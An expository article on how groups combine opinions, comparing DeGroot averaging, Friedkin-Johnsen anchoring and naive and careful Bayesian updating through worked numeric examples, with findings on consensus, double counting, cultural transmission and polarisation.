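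Another experiment tested this by asking the second student how probable it was that the peer had seen a green ball. A Bayesian who trusts the peer would hardly change this probability after drawing a red ball, but the students lowered it substantially. In Anderson's terms, the later draw had reduced the weight of the peer's report.

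## What repeated averaging does to a group

Anderson's averaging rule describes one person's judgment. In a group, the neighbours whose opinions go into that judgment are revising theirs too, so each round of averaging produces new opinions to average. In *Social Influence Network Theory*, the sociologist Noah Friedkin bases his account of group opinion on this repetition. He assumes that people combine conflicting opinions as if by a "cognitive algebra" of weighted averaging, an idea he credits to Anderson. The weights that members give one another form a network of influence.

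Others had reached the same formula in a different way. The social psychologist John French published a version in 1956, Frank Harary in 1959 and the statistician Morris DeGroot in 1974. *Social influence and opinions* (Friedkin and Johnsen, 1990) shows that the three versions differ only in the weights they allow. French gave equal weight to everyone who influences a person, Harary let a person's own opinion count differently from the rest, and DeGroot allowed any weights.

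*Opinion Dynamics and the Evolution of Social Power in Influence Networks* (Jia, MirTabatabaei et al., 2015) calls Anderson's theory "seminal" for trying to establish averaging as a basic operation of the mind. The theory gives the network models a psychological foundation, but only for one revision at a time, because an experiment on a single judgment can't show whether people will give the same neighbours the same weights when those neighbours speak again.

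### Three people estimate a distance

Let x(t) be the list of everyone's opinions after t rounds, and let W be a table with one row for each member, showing how much weight that member gives to each person in the group. The weights in a row add up to one. Multiplying x(t) by W gives everyone's weighted average at once, so the DeGroot rule, with its fixed weights, is:

x(t + 1) = W x(t)

In *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Golub and Jackson (2010) give an example with three people. Ann takes the average of what Ben and Cleo last said, Ben adopts whatever Ann last said, and Cleo adopts whatever Ben last said. Suppose they are estimating the distance to a town, and Ann starts at 40 kilometres, Ben at 50 and Cleo at 90.

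| Round | Ann | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| 1 | 70 | 40 | 50 |
| 2 | 45 | 70 | 40 |
| 3 | 55 | 45 | 70 |
| 6 | 56.3 | 50 | 57.5 |
| 10 | 53.4 | 55 | 53.1 |
| In the long run | 54 | 54 | 54 |

The members eventually agree on 54. The plain average of their first estimates is 60, but their opinions don't count equally. Golub and Jackson define a member's influence as the share of the final consensus that comes from that member's starting opinion. To find these shares, one solves for values at which each person's influence equals the sum of the influences of those who listen to them, each multiplied by the attention that listener pays them.

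Only Ann listens to Cleo, and she gives her half of her attention, so Cleo has half as much influence as Ann. Only Ben listens to Ann, and he gives her all of his attention, so Ann and Ben have equal influence. The shares of influence are therefore 2/5 for Ann, 2/5 for Ben and 1/5 for Cleo, and the consensus is 0.4 × 40 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.2 × 90 = 54. This weighted sum is 54 in every row of the table, apart from rounding, so the group can't settle on any other value.

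Two conditions guarantee a consensus whatever the starting opinions. The first is that everyone can influence everyone else, directly or through others. The second is that the lengths of the closed loops in the network have no common divisor greater than one, which rules out endless cycles. For example, if Ann and Ben each adopt the other's opinion, they swap 40 and 50 forever. In the three-person example, Ann and Ben form a loop of two and all three people form a loop of three, so the second condition holds. If Cleo copied Ann instead of Ben, every loop would have an even length, and Ann would alternate between 70 and 40 forever. When everyone can influence everyone else, one member who gives some weight to their own current opinion is enough to prevent such cycles.

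The first round of averaging can match Bayesian updating if the estimates are independent and the weights are proportional to their precisions. Double counting starts in the second round because the members keep using the same weights.

Acemoglu and Ozdaglar (2010), in *Opinion Dynamics and Learning in Social Networks*, point out how extreme this double counting can become. Suppose Ann starts at 40 and splits her weight equally between herself and Ben, who says 60 and never changes his mind. She moves to 50, then 55, then 57.5, and eventually approaches 60, though Ben tells her nothing new after the first round. If she keeps track of the total weight, as in Anderson's rule, but counts each repetition as a new item, she moves more slowly, to 50, 53.3 and 55, but still approaches 60. To avoid this, she has to recognise that Ben is repeating himself and give the repetition no weight.

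### When a large group gets it right

A group can reach consensus on a wrong estimate. If everyone copies Ann, they all agree after one round on her estimate, including its error. Golub and Jackson assume that the members' first estimates are independent and correct on average, and that no member starts out arbitrarily well informed. They show that, as the group grows, the consensus then approaches the truth if and only if the most influential member's influence shrinks to zero.

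The condition is easiest to check when links run both ways and people weight all their neighbours equally, because each person's influence is then proportional to their number of links. Suppose there are 1,000 people, each counted as their own neighbour, and an individual's estimate is typically off by 10 kilometres. In a ring, everyone has three links and a thousandth of the influence, so the consensus is typically off by about 0.3 kilometres. In a star, the person in the middle has 1,000 links and everyone else has two, which gives the middle person a third of the influence. The consensus is then typically off by 3.3 kilometres, and adding more people hardly reduces the error. The star reaches agreement much sooner than the ring, but Golub and Jackson note that the speed of agreement is unrelated to how accurate the consensus is.

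A small group can also spoil the result if everyone gives it a little weight. If all readers give 5 per cent of their weight to the same newspaper columnist, she has at least 4.8 per cent of the influence however many readers there are, so her error never averages out. If she ignores everyone else, her readers eventually adopt her opinion completely.

Uneven influence does much less harm than this in some small groups. If Ann, Ben and Cleo each have a typical error of 10 kilometres, their consensus has a typical error of 6 kilometres, compared with 5.8 for a plain average. Golub and Jackson's condition requires only that the mistakes cancel out as the group grows, not that the group make the best use of its information.

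The DeGroot rule assumes that everyone starts with an estimate, and this assumption affects how much influence each person has. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) extends the rule to groups in which only some members know anything at first. An informed member's influence then depends on how many people are closer to that member than to any other informed person, with well-connected people counting for more. In a ring of 100 people, for example, only Ann, Ben and Cleo might start with estimates. Ann and Ben sit side by side and Cleo sits opposite them. Cleo's estimate reaches about half the ring first, so it gets about half the weight, while Ann's and Ben's get about a quarter each. If everyone in the ring had started with an estimate, all the estimates would have had equal weight.

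### Keeping some of one's first opinion

Under the DeGroot rule, a first opinion survives only in what people go on saying. Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen proposed that people also return to it in every round:

new opinion = a × (weighted average of current opinions) + (1 − a) × own first opinion

The number a, between 0 and 1, measures how open a person is to influence, and it can differ between people. When a = 1 for everyone, the rule is the DeGroot rule. When a is lower, the rule more closely resembles Anderson's, because the initial impression keeps its own weight.

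Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo have the same network and the same first estimates as before, but each gives half the weight to their own first estimate. Their estimates are 55, 45 and 70 kilometres after one round, and eventually settle at 50, 50 and 70. Ann and Ben happen to agree, but Cleo's estimate stays 20 kilometres from theirs however long the discussion continues. The table shows where each final estimate comes from.

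| | Share from Ann's first estimate | Share from Ben's | Share from Cleo's | Final opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 62% | 23% | 15% | 50 |
| Ben | 31% | 62% | 8% | 50 |
| Cleo | 15% | 31% | 54% | 70 |

Ben never listens to Cleo, yet 8 per cent of his final opinion comes from her through Ann. If all three gave only a tenth of the weight to their first estimates, they would settle at about 53.5, 53.1 and 56.8. As that weight shrinks towards zero, all three opinions approach the DeGroot consensus of 54.

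The change also removes the problem of the neighbour whose opinion never changes. If Ann gives half her weight to her first estimate of 40 and half to Ben's constant 60, she moves to 50 and stays there, because she averages the same two numbers each time instead of adding Ben's to a total that already includes it. She can still double count when Ben's opinion changes, because her own opinion may have caused some of that change.

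Earlier models had trouble explaining lasting disagreement. Friedkin recalls that Robert Abelson examined a broad class of them in 1964, was frustrated that they all led to consensus, and turned to computer simulation to explain why real groups stay divided. In the Friedkin-Johnsen rule, a little attachment to first opinions is enough to keep a group divided.

Friedkin applied an adapted version of the rule to five groups involved in school board decisions, surveying 267 people. They disagreed about whether to fund schools strictly by number of students or give more to low-performing schools. He estimated who influenced whom from ties of discussion, advice and friendship, then used the rule to work backwards from current opinions to the starting opinions of a few influential members. In one group, 61 per cent favoured funding by number of students. When he simulated the same discussion with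 one influential administrator neutral instead of in favour, the figure fell to 21 per cent, and when he reversed that administrator's view it fell to 6 per cent. These results show how much one person can matter if the rule is right, but they aren't evidence for the rule, since Friedkin had relied on it to estimate the starting opinions.

### Agreement without certainty

The examples so far have tracked best guesses, but DeGroot wrote his rule for whole belief distributions. Abramson explains in *Some Selected Consensus Approaches* that each member replaces their distribution with a weighted average of everyone's, which is repeated linear pooling. When the group reaches consensus, every member holds the same mixture of the starting distributions, weighted by the same influence weights as before.

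Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo's first beliefs about the distance are bell curves centred on 40, 50 and 90 kilometres, each with a standard deviation of 10. Under the DeGroot rule, they all end with the same curve, which has a large hump around 45 and a smaller one around 90. Its mean is 54 and its standard deviation is 21, so they agree completely but each is less certain than at the start. If their evidence was independent and none of them had any idea of the distance beforehand, their combined evidence supports a belief with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 5.8.

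The curve is wide partly because the group's members disagree, and partly because linear pooling doesn't narrow beliefs even when they are identical. However many rounds the group goes through, no answer can end up with a higher probability than its most confident supporter gave it at the start. Repeated log-linear pooling doesn't have this limit.

This also limits what Golub and Jackson's theorem guarantees. The theorem concerns estimates that are correct on average, which probabilities for a yes-or-no question are not. Suppose each member of a very large ring starts from even odds and draws one chip from the red bag, which is 70 per cent red. About 70 per cent of them will say 0.7 and the rest will say 0.3, so the group converges on 0.58. Members who take that figure at face value remain almost undecided, even though together they have seen enough chips to be practically certain. An outsider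 who knew how they had reached 0.58 could work out that the bag was red, because a blue bag would have led them to 0.42.

### Newcomers who sample one opinion

Piccione and Rubinstein show that averaging can fail even when each person does it only once, without endless rounds in which people hear the same evidence again and again. In their model, the true state of the world is either a or b, and both are equally likely beforehand. A newcomer to the society receives a private signal of the true state, and the signal is wrong with a known probability below one half. The newcomer also hears the opinion of one randomly chosen member, which is the probability that member assigns to state a. The newcomer's own opinion is the plain average of that probability and the one the private signal justifies.

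Piccione and Rubinstein look for a stable distribution of opinions, one in which newcomers' opinions have the same distribution as everyone else's. They prove that exactly one such distribution exists for each state of the world. Half of a newcomer's opinion comes from their own signal, a quarter from the signal of the person they sampled, an eighth from the signal of whoever that person had sampled, and so on. The chain of signals is endless, but opinions vary about as much as they would if each person had averaged only three private signals.

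Take an error rate of 1/3. A signal for state a justifies a probability of 2/3, and a signal for state b justifies 1/3. Every opinion is an average of these two numbers, so none can fall outside them. This is how opinions are distributed if the true state is a:

| Probability given to the true state | Share of the population |
|---|---|
| 1/3 to 5/12 | 1/9 |
| 5/12 to 1/2 | 2/9 |
| 1/2 to 7/12 | 2/9 |
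| 7/12 to 2/3 | 4/9 |

A third of the population leans towards the wrong state, the same proportion as if nobody listened to anyone. This is because a sampled opinion never overturns a person's own signal. A newcomer with a wrong signal starts from 1/3, and since nobody in the society is more than 2/3 sure, averaging can bring the newcomer up to 1/2 at most. Listening also leaves the average opinion unchanged at 5/9, and only narrows the spread around it.

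A society that averages opinions can't stay certain of the truth, even if it starts out certain. Suppose everyone is certain of the true state, a, and each generation then samples from the one before. A newcomer with a correct signal averages 2/3 with 1 and drops to 5/6. After ten generations, the original certainty makes up less than a thousandth of anyone's opinion. Among Bayesians, certainty of the truth is stable, because a newcomer who meets someone certain becomes certain too, whatever their own signal. This doesn't prove that a Bayesian society would reach certainty from every starting point.

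Piccione and Rubinstein also consider a worse shortcut than averaging, which is to take the higher of two probabilities, as some students in their survey did. If newcomers do this with their probabilities for state a, everyone in a stable population gives that state a probability of at least 2/3, even when the true state is b.

### When the weights change

One objection to this account is that people change the weights they give each other. They notice when a neighbour is repeating himself, come to trust some people more than others, or stop listening. Abramson describes an experiment by Moskowitz and Bajgier in which groups revised their distributions over several rounds. The weights were unstable at first, and people with narrower distributions tended to receive more weight.

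Samprit Chatterjee and Eugene Seneta found a condition under which a group reaches consensus even if the weights change from round to round. For each member, take the smallest weight that anyone in the group gives that member's opinion. The largest of these is the number for the round, and if the numbers for all rounds add up to infinity, the group will agree. Suppose Ann's estimate is 40 kilometres and Ben's is 60, and each gives the other a weight of 1/3 in the first round, then 1/4, then 1/5, and so on. They are becoming more stubborn, but slowly enough that the sum grows without limit, and after ten rounds they are only 0.3 kilometres apart. If the weights are instead 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, halving each time, the sum never exceeds 1/2, and Ann and Ben settle near 47.1 and 52.9 kilometres.

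Weights can also depend on the opinions. In the models of Ulrich Krause and Rainer Hegselmann that Acemoglu and Ozdaglar review, people listen only to those whose opinions are close enough to their own. If Ann, Ben and Cleo ignore anyone more than 20 kilometres away and average the remaining opinions equally, including their own, Ann and Ben meet at 45 and Cleo stays at 90. In general, such groups break up into clusters that agree internally and ignore one another. This seems the most realistic of the changes, since Huang found that people discount distant opinions, as did Molleman and colleagues. But participants in both studies still gave those opinions some weight, and even a small weight can be enough to bring the clusters together eventually.

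Acemoglu and Ozdaglar also describe a model in which people meet in pairs at random. When two ordinary members meet and reach agreement, both move to the midpoint of their opinions. This leaves the group's average unchanged, so Ann, Ben and Cleo would end at 60. The model also includes "forceful" members, who often influence others without changing their own minds. As long as they occasionally listen, the group still reaches a consensus, but the opinion it settles on depends on who met whom first. Forceful members distort the consensus less in a well-connected group, because the rest of the group moderates their opinions before those opinions spread far.

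Influence may also shift from one topic to the next. Jia and colleagues assume that people who had more influence over the last issue give their own opinions more weight on the next one. In the three-person network, Ann and Ben's shares of influence would then grow from 2/5 each to 3/7, while Cleo's would fall from 1/5 to 1/7. Jia and colleagues show that influence tends to concentrate in the most influential members unless all members start with equal positions in the network.

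The objection is weaker against Piccione and Rubinstein's newcomers, who average only once, but they could still weight their own signals differently. If a newcomer's own signal counts for a tenth instead of a half, opinions vary only as much as if everyone had averaged 19 signals. Most people would then lean the right way, but the average opinion would still be 5/9, and nobody would be more than 2/3 sure.

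Better weights can therefore improve a group's best guesses, but they can't make any member more confident than the most confident member was at the start. Friedkin, Proskurnikov and Bullo (2021), in *Group dynamics on multidimensional object threat appraisals*, derive this limit as a testable prediction of the Friedkin-Johnsen rule, under which opinions never leave their starting range and a group that starts in agreement keeps its opinion. The limit holds for any weights, fixed or changing, as long as every revision is an average.

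## What Bayesian updating does to a group

Group members who follow Bayes' rule can end up more confident than any of them was at the start. If three people think a bag is equally likely to hold 70% or 30% red chips, and each draws one red chip from it, each then believes with probability 0.7 that the bag is mostly red. Their three chips together justify 0.93. Careful Bayesians stop at 0.93 when they talk, because they allow for who heard what from whom. Naive ones can go past it, because in every round they apply Bayes' rule to their neighbours' current beliefs as though these were fresh evidence.

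### Agreement among careful Bayesians

The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior and their posteriors are common knowledge, the posteriors must be equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's posterior, each knows that the other knows, and so on. Repeatedly telling each other their posteriors moves them towards common knowledge, because each announcement either rules out some of the evidence the speaker might have had or was already predictable.

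Agreement doesn't guarantee that the group has used its evidence. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins, Ann sees one and Ben sees the other, and the question is whether the coins match. Each puts the probability of a match at 0.5 and learns nothing from hearing the other's estimate, so they keep agreeing, although they could work out the answer by telling each other what they saw.

This can't happen if the members' private signals are independent given the true answer, as the chips are. In that case, according to *From Agreement to Asymptotic Learning* (2011), any conversation that makes everyone's beliefs common knowledge also combines their evidence correctly. Suppose it is common knowledge that everyone is at 0.7 for the red bag. Ann would then be at 0.7 whichever of the still-possible sets of chips she held, so among those possibilities her evidence is uncorrelated with the colour of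 the bag. The same is true of everyone else's evidence, so the sum of all their log likelihood ratios is also uncorrelated with the colour. But a higher sum always makes the red bag more probable, so the sum can be uncorrelated with the colour only if it has just one possible value left. That value must support a belief of 0.7.

Agreement on best guesses guarantees less. Suppose only two bags in ten are red, and each of a thousand people draws one chip. A red chip raises the probability of the red bag from 0.2 only to 0.37, so everyone guesses "blue" whatever they drew. They agree at once and learn nothing, although the thousand chips together would show which bag it is. Someone who had drawn enough red chips would guess "red", and the others could learn from that guess. This is why *From Agreement to Asymptotic Learning* can show that agreement on guesses is enough for a large group to learn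 the truth if private evidence can be arbitrarily strong.

*Asymptotic Learning on Bayesian Social Networks* (Mossel, 2012) proves a similar result for people who start from even odds and repeatedly see their neighbours' best guesses. As the group grows, the probability that they learn the truth approaches one, provided that links run both ways and the strength of private evidence varies continuously. The proof relies on distant parts of a large network reaching their conclusions almost independently, so they are unlikely to all make the same mistake. Learning can fail if private beliefs take only a few values, such as 0.7 and 0.3, or if links run one way. For example, if a thousand readers hear only one columnist, who hears nobody, each reader has the evidence of at most two people.

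An example shows what allowing for repetition involves. Ann and Cleo each talk to Ben but not to each other. Ann and Ben each draw a red chip, and Cleo draws a blue one. With log odds measured in chips, red counts as +1 and blue as −1, so Ann and Ben start at +1 and Cleo at −1. After one round, Ann is at +2, Ben at +1 and Cleo at 0. Ben has now heard from everyone, and his +1 is the correct total for the three draws.

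In the next round Ben says +1 again. Ann knows that his own chip and hers would have put him at +2, so Cleo must have told him −1, and Ann moves to +1. By the same reasoning Cleo also moves to +1, and everyone gives the red bag a probability of 0.7. Ann's calculation was:

Ann's new log odds = her latest + Ben's latest − Ben's previous − her own previous

Molavi, Tahbaz-Salehi and Jadbabaie (2017), in *A Theory of Non-Bayesian Social Learning*, prove that fully Bayesian members always use a sum of this kind in networks where a member who can receive someone's evidence by two separate routes also hears that person directly. Older reports may have negative weights in the sum. In other networks, the rule can be far more complicated, and exact inference can be intractable.

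Acemoglu and Ozdaglar find strong forces towards consensus in Bayesian models, even when a herd forms and the group loses most of its information. They conclude that these models are not a natural way to explain lasting disagreement.

### Learning only from the previous learner

Everyone in Ann's group keeps their own evidence, but when a language or custom passes down the generations, each learner may see only what the previous learner produced.

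Suppose everyone knows that three bags in ten are red and the rest are blue. The first person believes that the bag is red and shows the second person a chip drawn from a red bag. The second person applies Bayes' rule, picks a color with its posterior probability, and shows the third person a chip drawn from a bag of that color. The probability of believing that the bag is red is 0.40 for the second person, 0.31 for the third and 0.30 for the fourth. It would also have approached 0.30 if the first person had believed that the bag was blue, so after a few steps people's beliefs reflect only the prior.

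Each learner correctly infers what the previous one believes. But a single chip provides little evidence of that belief, so each learner relies heavily on the prior.

Passing on more observations slows the drift. Griffiths, Lewandowsky and Kalish (2013), in *The Effects of Cultural Transmission Are Modulated by the Amount of Information*, calculate its speed for learners who estimate the mean of a bell curve. In each generation, the expected distance from the prior mean shrinks by a factor of:

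c = 1 / (1 + σ² / (m × s²))

Here m is the number of observations each learner passes on, σ² is their variance and s² is the variance of the prior. Suppose the two variances are equal, the prior mean is 50 kilometres and the first learner sees observations that average 90. After ten generations, the expected average is 50 if each learner passes on one observation, 54 with four and 81 with forty.

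Griffiths and colleagues arranged 135 people in chains to test the effect of the number of observations. Participants saw a bar, clicked a position on a scale and then learned the correct one. People find it easiest to learn that longer bars go with higher positions, but the first person in each chain learned the opposite relation. Each later person learned from the previous person's answers. When participants learned from only four observations, all five chains switched to the easier relation after one to ten generations. When they learned from forty, either all different or four repeated ten times, only two of the five chains in each condition had switched by the eleventh generation.

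The result supports the prediction about speed, though there were only five chains per condition. The switches were sudden, whereas the model with a smooth prior predicts gradual change. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that people's priors have several peaks.

### Sampling a belief from the last generation

A population can accumulate evidence over generations if newcomers start from what others believe instead of from the original prior. Hardy, Krafft and colleagues (2022), in *Overcoming Individual Limitations Through Distributed Computation*, describe a simple way to do this, which they call social sampling. A newcomer picks a random member of the previous generation and checks that person's belief against some new evidence. The newcomer accepts the belief with a probability proportional to how likely the evidence would be if the belief were true, and otherwise picks someone else.

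Suppose half the population believes that the bag is red, and the next generation sees a red chip. Newcomers accept "red" with probability 0.7 and "blue" with probability 0.3, so 70 per cent of them end up believing in the red bag. If the following generation also sees a red chip, the figure rises to 84 per cent. These are the same numbers that a single Bayesian would reach after one and two red chips, although nobody in the population holds anything but a yes-or-no belief. If a share p of the population believes in the red bag, then after a red chip:

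new share = 0.7p / (0.7p + 0.3(1 − p))

This is Bayes' rule with the popularity of a belief in place of its prior probability. It holds exactly only in an infinitely large population. It also depends on people accepting beliefs at random in the right proportions. If everyone chose the more probable answer, the whole population would believe in the red bag after one red chip, and the next generation couldn't tell how much evidence there had been.

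Hardy and colleagues ran two experiments with chains of ten generations. In the first, 600 people classified imaginary gemstones in groups of 20 per generation. For each possible label, participants saw four new test results, which were positive 60 per cent of the time if the label was correct and 30 per cent if it was not. They also saw the labels that a random member of the previous generation had chosen and could ask to see someone else's.

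A label's popularity had a correlation of 0.60 with all the evidence so far and 0.88 with the latest evidence. In a regression on both, the coefficient was 0.24 for the total evidence and 0.91 for the latest. The groups therefore accumulated information, but people relied mostly on what they had just seen. They asked for another person's labels in only 19 per cent of trials. A version of social sampling in which people follow the proportion of positive results predicted popularity about as well as the Bayesian version, and both did only slightly better than a model in which people ignored one another.

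In the second experiment, 1,000 people chose parts for a spaceship after seeing someone else's design and which of its parts had failed. The correlation between popularity and total evidence ranged from 0.16, with five people per generation and a single test flight, to 0.65, with 20 people, four flights and more informative failures. Bayesian social sampling predicted choices better than the two rival models in four of the five conditions, but simple copying did best in the fifth, where the evidence was strongest. The researchers designed both tasks to match their model, so the results show that people can accumulate evidence this way under favourable conditions.

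### When every report counts as news

The naive case can begin with perfectly good reasoning. In Rahimian and Jadbabaie (2016), in *Bayesian Heuristics for Group Decisions*, members hear their neighbours' beliefs for the first time when those beliefs rest only on a prior and private evidence. Each member can therefore divide out the priors and multiply, as in the earlier example with three kinds of bag. Rahimian and Jadbabaie then assume that members form a habit and keep using this formula:

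new belief in a hypothesis ∝ own current belief × product of (each neighbour's current belief / that neighbour's prior)

The symbol ∝ means that the member rescales the results to add up to one. From the second round on, members double-count evidence, because the formula treats everything in a neighbour's belief as private evidence.

If everyone starts from an even prior, the division changes nothing, and members simply add their neighbours' current log odds to their own. Let x(t) be the list of everyone's log odds, let A be a table with a 1 wherever one member hears another and a 0 elsewhere, and let I be the table that keeps each member's own log odds:

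x(t + 1) = (I + A) x(t)

This resembles the DeGroot rule, but the weights in each row add up to more than one. The table shows what happens if Ann, Ben and Cleo follow it with the same three chips as before. Each cell gives the log odds in chips and the probability of the red bag.

| Round | Ann | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | +1 (0.70) | +1 (0.70) | −1 (0.30) |
| 1 | +2 (0.84) | +1 (0.70) | 0 (0.50) |
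| 2 | +3 (0.93) | +3 (0.93) | +1 (0.70) |
| 3 | +6 (0.994) | +7 (0.997) | +4 (0.967) |
| 4 | +13 (0.99998) | +17 (0.9999994) | +11 (0.9999) |

After four rounds Ben is as confident as if he had seen 17 more reds than blues, though the group has drawn only three chips. The right answer is still 0.7, which Ben held after the first round, but his later updates moved him away from it.

Rahimian and Jadbabaie prove that this happens in any network where everyone can influence everyone else. Members become certain of the hypothesis with the highest sum of log likelihoods, weighted by each person's centrality, a measure of how well placed they are in the network. If hypotheses tie, they share the probability equally. In this network Ben's centrality is about 1.4 times that of the others, so the group can become certain of the wrong answer. Suppose Ben draws three reds, and Ann and Cleo draw two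 blues each. Taken together, the seven chips give the blue bag a probability of 0.7, but after five rounds Ann and Cleo are 98.6 per cent sure of the red bag and Ben is 99.7 per cent sure.

If everyone hears and is heard by the same number of people, all members are equally central and the group picks the hypothesis its evidence favours. The group still becomes certain of that hypothesis.

Linear pooling has the opposite fault. In the earlier example of the distance to a town, Ann, Ben and Cleo's beliefs are bell curves centred on 40, 50 and 90 kilometres, each with a standard deviation of 10. Suppose each now hears the other two, their evidence is independent, and none had any idea of the distance beforehand. All the rules in the table give a mean of 60 after every round, but the standard deviations, in kilometres, differ widely.

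| Round | Careful Bayesian updating | Naive multiplication | Log-linear pooling, equal weights adding up to one | Linear pooling, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 10 | 23.8 |
| 2 | 5.8 | 3.3 | 10 | 23.8 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 1.9 | 10 | 23.8 |
| 10 | 5.8 | 0.04 | 10 | 23.8 |

Naive Bayesians end up sure of the distance to within about 40 metres from just three rough estimates, whereas people who pool linearly never become more certain, however long they talk.

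An observer who recorded only best guesses would miss this difference. Rahimian and Jadbabaie show that when members announce estimates of a quantity instead of their full beliefs, the formula can become the DeGroot rule. This requires members to start with no prior leaning and to have evidence of suitably balanced quality. A group whose estimates follow the DeGroot rule may therefore consist of naive Bayesians who double count evidence.

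### Forgetting and fresh evidence

Molavi and colleagues reach the same kind of rule without assuming that anyone starts out Bayesian. They assume that members use only their neighbours' latest beliefs and ignore how those beliefs came about, which they call imperfect recall. They also assume that a member treats all hypotheses alike and becomes more confident in a hypothesis when a neighbour does. With at least three hypotheses, one further assumption then determines the type of rule:

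- If a member's relative confidence in two hypotheses depends only on the neighbours' relative confidence in those two, the member must add up log odds with some set of positive weights.
- If a member's probability for a hypothesis depends only on the neighbours' probabilities for that hypothesis, the member must average probabilities, as in the DeGroot rule.

Both rules therefore discount earlier information in the same way. If new evidence keeps arriving, the long-run result depends on whether the weights add up to one.

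Suppose Ann and Ben each draw a new chip from the red bag in every round, and each adds the chip's log odds to the full log odds that both of them held in the previous round. The weights on those earlier beliefs add up to two, so the weight of old evidence doubles in every round. The first time they draw chips of the same colour, that pair outweighs everything they will draw later. Two reds have a probability of 0.49 and two blues 0.09, so the chance that the first matching pair is blue is 0.09/0.58, or about 16 per cent. In that case they become certain of the blue bag, even if they go on drawing chips forever.

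If they instead give each belief a weight of a half, each chip permanently shifts their average log odds by half as much as it should. They learn the truth, but more slowly than careful Bayesians. If the weights are 0.4 each, the effect of old evidence fades, and neither can ever be more than 98.6 per cent sure. Molavi and colleagues prove this pattern in general. A group can become certain of a falsehood if the weights add up to more than one, and it stays uncertain forever if they add up to less. With weights that add up to one and don't fade too quickly, the group learns the truth whether members combine log odds or average probabilities. Fresh private evidence can narrow beliefs even when members average probabilities.

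Sharing evidence instead of beliefs is a more direct remedy. In *Belief sharing*, Çatal, Van de Maele and colleagues (2024) simulated agents that searched a network of locations for an object. When the agents exchanged whole beliefs, two that began with the same slight hunch grew steadily surer of it without seeing anything new. In another run, four agents began with a strong false belief about where the object was. Each eventually visited that place and didn't see the object, but the others' reports outweighed what it saw. Both problems disappeared when the agents shared only the likelihoods of their latest observations. In ordinary searches, however, agents that shared beliefs found the object about as often as those that shared likelihoods.

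This remedy assumes that everyone interprets the evidence correctly. Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides (2026), in *Contagious Misinterpretations*, study people who combine log beliefs using weights that add up to one, but who also pick up from one another what each hypothesis predicts. In their example, four people in five are vaccinated but only half of the severe cases are, so the vaccine clearly helps. An influential commentator insists that if the vaccine worked, only one severe case in ten would be vaccinated. Under that reading, the probability of seeing a vaccinated patient and then an unvaccinated one is 0.1 × 0.9 if the vaccine works and 0.8 × 0.2 if it doesn't, so each such pair multiplies the odds that the vaccine doesn't work by about 1.8. Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides prove that a group can in this way unanimously adopt a hypothesis it would have rejected if members had shared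 only their beliefs. An accurate interpretation can spread the same way and correct a group that had been misreading its evidence.

### Doubt about sources

The groups discussed so far ended up agreeing, rightly or wrongly. Bayesians move apart less easily. *Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg, 2026) describes an earlier proof by Baliga, Hanany and Klibanoff about a single question whose answers have a natural order. If two Bayesians see the same public evidence and agree on how probable it is under each answer, the evidence can't shift one person's whole belief distribution towards lower answers and the other's towards higher ones, even if their priors differ.

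The proof doesn't apply if people are also unsure whether to trust the source. Suppose a commentator is either right 80 per cent of the time or wrong 80 per cent of the time, and two listeners think these equally likely. The commentator says that a tax cut worked. Ann was already 90 per cent sure that it did, and Ben was 90 per cent sure that it didn't. Neither changes their mind about the tax cut, but Ann's probability that the commentator is reliable rises to 74 per cent and Ben's falls to 26 per cent. The commentator then makes a claim about something else, which both listeners had thought 50 per cent likely to be true. Both follow Bayes' rule, and Ann's probability for the claim rises to 64 per cent while Ben's falls to 36 per cent.

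In *Knowledge through social networks*, Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024) simulated groups of 30, 60 and 90 agents that judged a single claim. In each of 50 steps, an agent had a 10 per cent chance of receiving evidence from the world. An agent that was more than 80 per cent sure of an answer sometimes told its neighbours so. Some agents trusted every source to be right 66 per cent of the time. Others started with the same average trust but revised it depending on whether a report fitted their own beliefs. For comparison, each agent had a counterpart that saw the same evidence from the world but never communicated.

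The researchers called a group polarised if at least one agent was more than 99.9 per cent sure that the claim was true and another was more than 99.9 per cent sure that it was false. Without communication, agents with fixed trust never polarised, but some groups of agents that revised their trust did. Communication made polarisation more common among both kinds of agent. Communication and trust revision could also reinforce each other, and their combined effect grew with the size of the network, even though the number of neighbours per agent stayed the same. Revising trust made surprisingly little difference to the average accuracy of beliefs.

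These agents were naive Bayesians, because they treated their sources as independent. They also said only "true" or "false", so one cluster could repeat an answer until all its members were certain of it, and another cluster could become certain of the opposite answer in the same way.

Richer communication doesn't necessarily prevent a split. *Why do echo chambers form?* (Perfors and Navarro, 2019) describes groups of six or 18 agents who judged both what was true and whom to trust, and who communicated by giving examples drawn from their current beliefs. Groups whose members started far apart relative to the spread of their beliefs usually broke into camps that trusted only their own members. Avoiding the contested topic increased trust, but beliefs on that topic drifted further apart. The divisions shrank considerably when a source that everyone trusted supplied 2 per cent of the data,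 and at about 4 per cent everyone trusted everyone.

### Talking to people who agree

Agents can also split into opposing camps without doubting their sources if they mostly meet others who think alike. In *Free Information Disrupts Even Bayesian Crowds*, Stein, Cruz and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 agents who each began with one piece of evidence about a yes-or-no question. The evidence was right 59 per cent of the time on average, and the agents knew how reliable each piece was. They then met in pairs and shared their best evidence, including more for the side they favoured. The researchers varied how strongly agents preferred partners with similar beliefs and how many pieces of evidence they could share at each meeting.

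When agents could pass on a lot of evidence and had no preference for similar partners, the group converged on the truth. When they could pass on just as much but strongly preferred similar partners, the group split into camps at opposite extremes. When agents could pass on only a little evidence, the results were moderately good whatever their preference.

Stein and colleagues conclude that limits on sharing may help a group whose members mostly talk to people like themselves. Their regressions support this only for extreme cases. Across the whole population, greater sharing capacity had a standardised effect of +0.22 on how much beliefs improved, and each standard deviation of preference for similar partners reduced this effect by 0.16. Extra capacity should therefore do harm only when that preference is well over one standard deviation above average. Even in the worst conditions, the average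 belief usually improved.

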